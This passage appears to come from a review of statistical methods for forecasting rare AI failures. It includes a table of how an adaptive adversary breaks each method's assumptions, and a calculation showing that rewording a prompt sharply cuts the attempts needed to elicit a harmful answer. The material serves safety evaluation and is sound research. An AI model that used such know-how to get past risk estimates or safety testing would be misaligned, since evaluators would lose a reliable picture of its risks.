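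The proposed remedy is to train systems so that their failures are easier to forecast. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) points out that this can help by reducing the worst risk, which makes the system safer, or by making the fitted line more accurate, which does not. It adds that the two effects are easy to confuse in experiments.

Angell and colleagues also combined their estimates for individual queries with extreme-value theory, which let them predict average and worst-case risk on new queries. But they found that harmless-looking rewordings could change a query's risk by several powers of ten. The forecast therefore depends heavily on which wordings are in the sample.

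### When the opponent adapts

Each of these methods relies on an assumption to extrapolate from cases the tester has seen to cases the tester has not, and an adversary can attack that assumption.

| Method | What it assumes | How an adaptive opponent breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| 3/n bound | Test conditions match those in use | Chooses conditions that the test rarely or never included |
| Search guided by weaker agents | Versions of the agent fail in similar situations | Uses a failure that the weaker agents did not show |
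| Importance sampling | The probabilities are known, and the tester's sampling covers every important kind of failure | Changes the probabilities, or uses a kind of failure that the sampling missed |
| Extrapolation from a less safe model | The failure rate changes smoothly between the two versions | Changes the prompt, so that the estimate no longer applies |
| Extreme-value forecast | New queries come from the same source, and the tail is smooth | Writes queries of a new kind, or learns from failed ones |
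| Activation extrapolation | Inputs come from a known source, and the parts of an activation vary independently | Chooses the input instead of leaving it to chance |

Estimates are most reliable for a fixed prompt, because the randomness comes from the model's answers rather than the attacker's behaviour. If a prompt has a one in 10,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, any attacker who keeps repeating it needs about 6,900 attempts for an even chance of success. But the attacker can also reword the prompt, and a wording that raises the chance to one in 100 reduces the number of attempts needed to about 69.

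Jones and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only adversaries who do not adapt. Their forecast for 100,000 queries assumes an attacker who tries them at random. An attacker who can recognise promising queries in advance may need far fewer attempts to find an equally dangerous one. The humanoid search selected its trials in this way, considering 10,000 poses for each one it tried.

A search guided by weaker agents may also become less informative if developers keep training against the failures it finds. The remaining failures will tend to be those the predictor missed, so a good result on the next search could mean that the predictor no longer directs the search to them. Similarly, Wu and Hilton note that when importance sampling is used to estimate failure, training a model to lower the estimate amounts to ordinary adversarial training on the failing inputs the search found. They hope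 that activation extrapolation could reduce failures that no search has found, but their experiments did not test this.

Jones and colleagues also raise an objection to searching for failures at all. A search may find failures too rare ever to occur in use, and miss others because it looks in the wrong place. It can miss failures whether or not there is an adversary. When users are honest, rarity is a good reason not to treat every discovered failure as urgent, but it is a much weaker reason when somebody is trying to cause the failure, as KataGo's cyclic attacker was.
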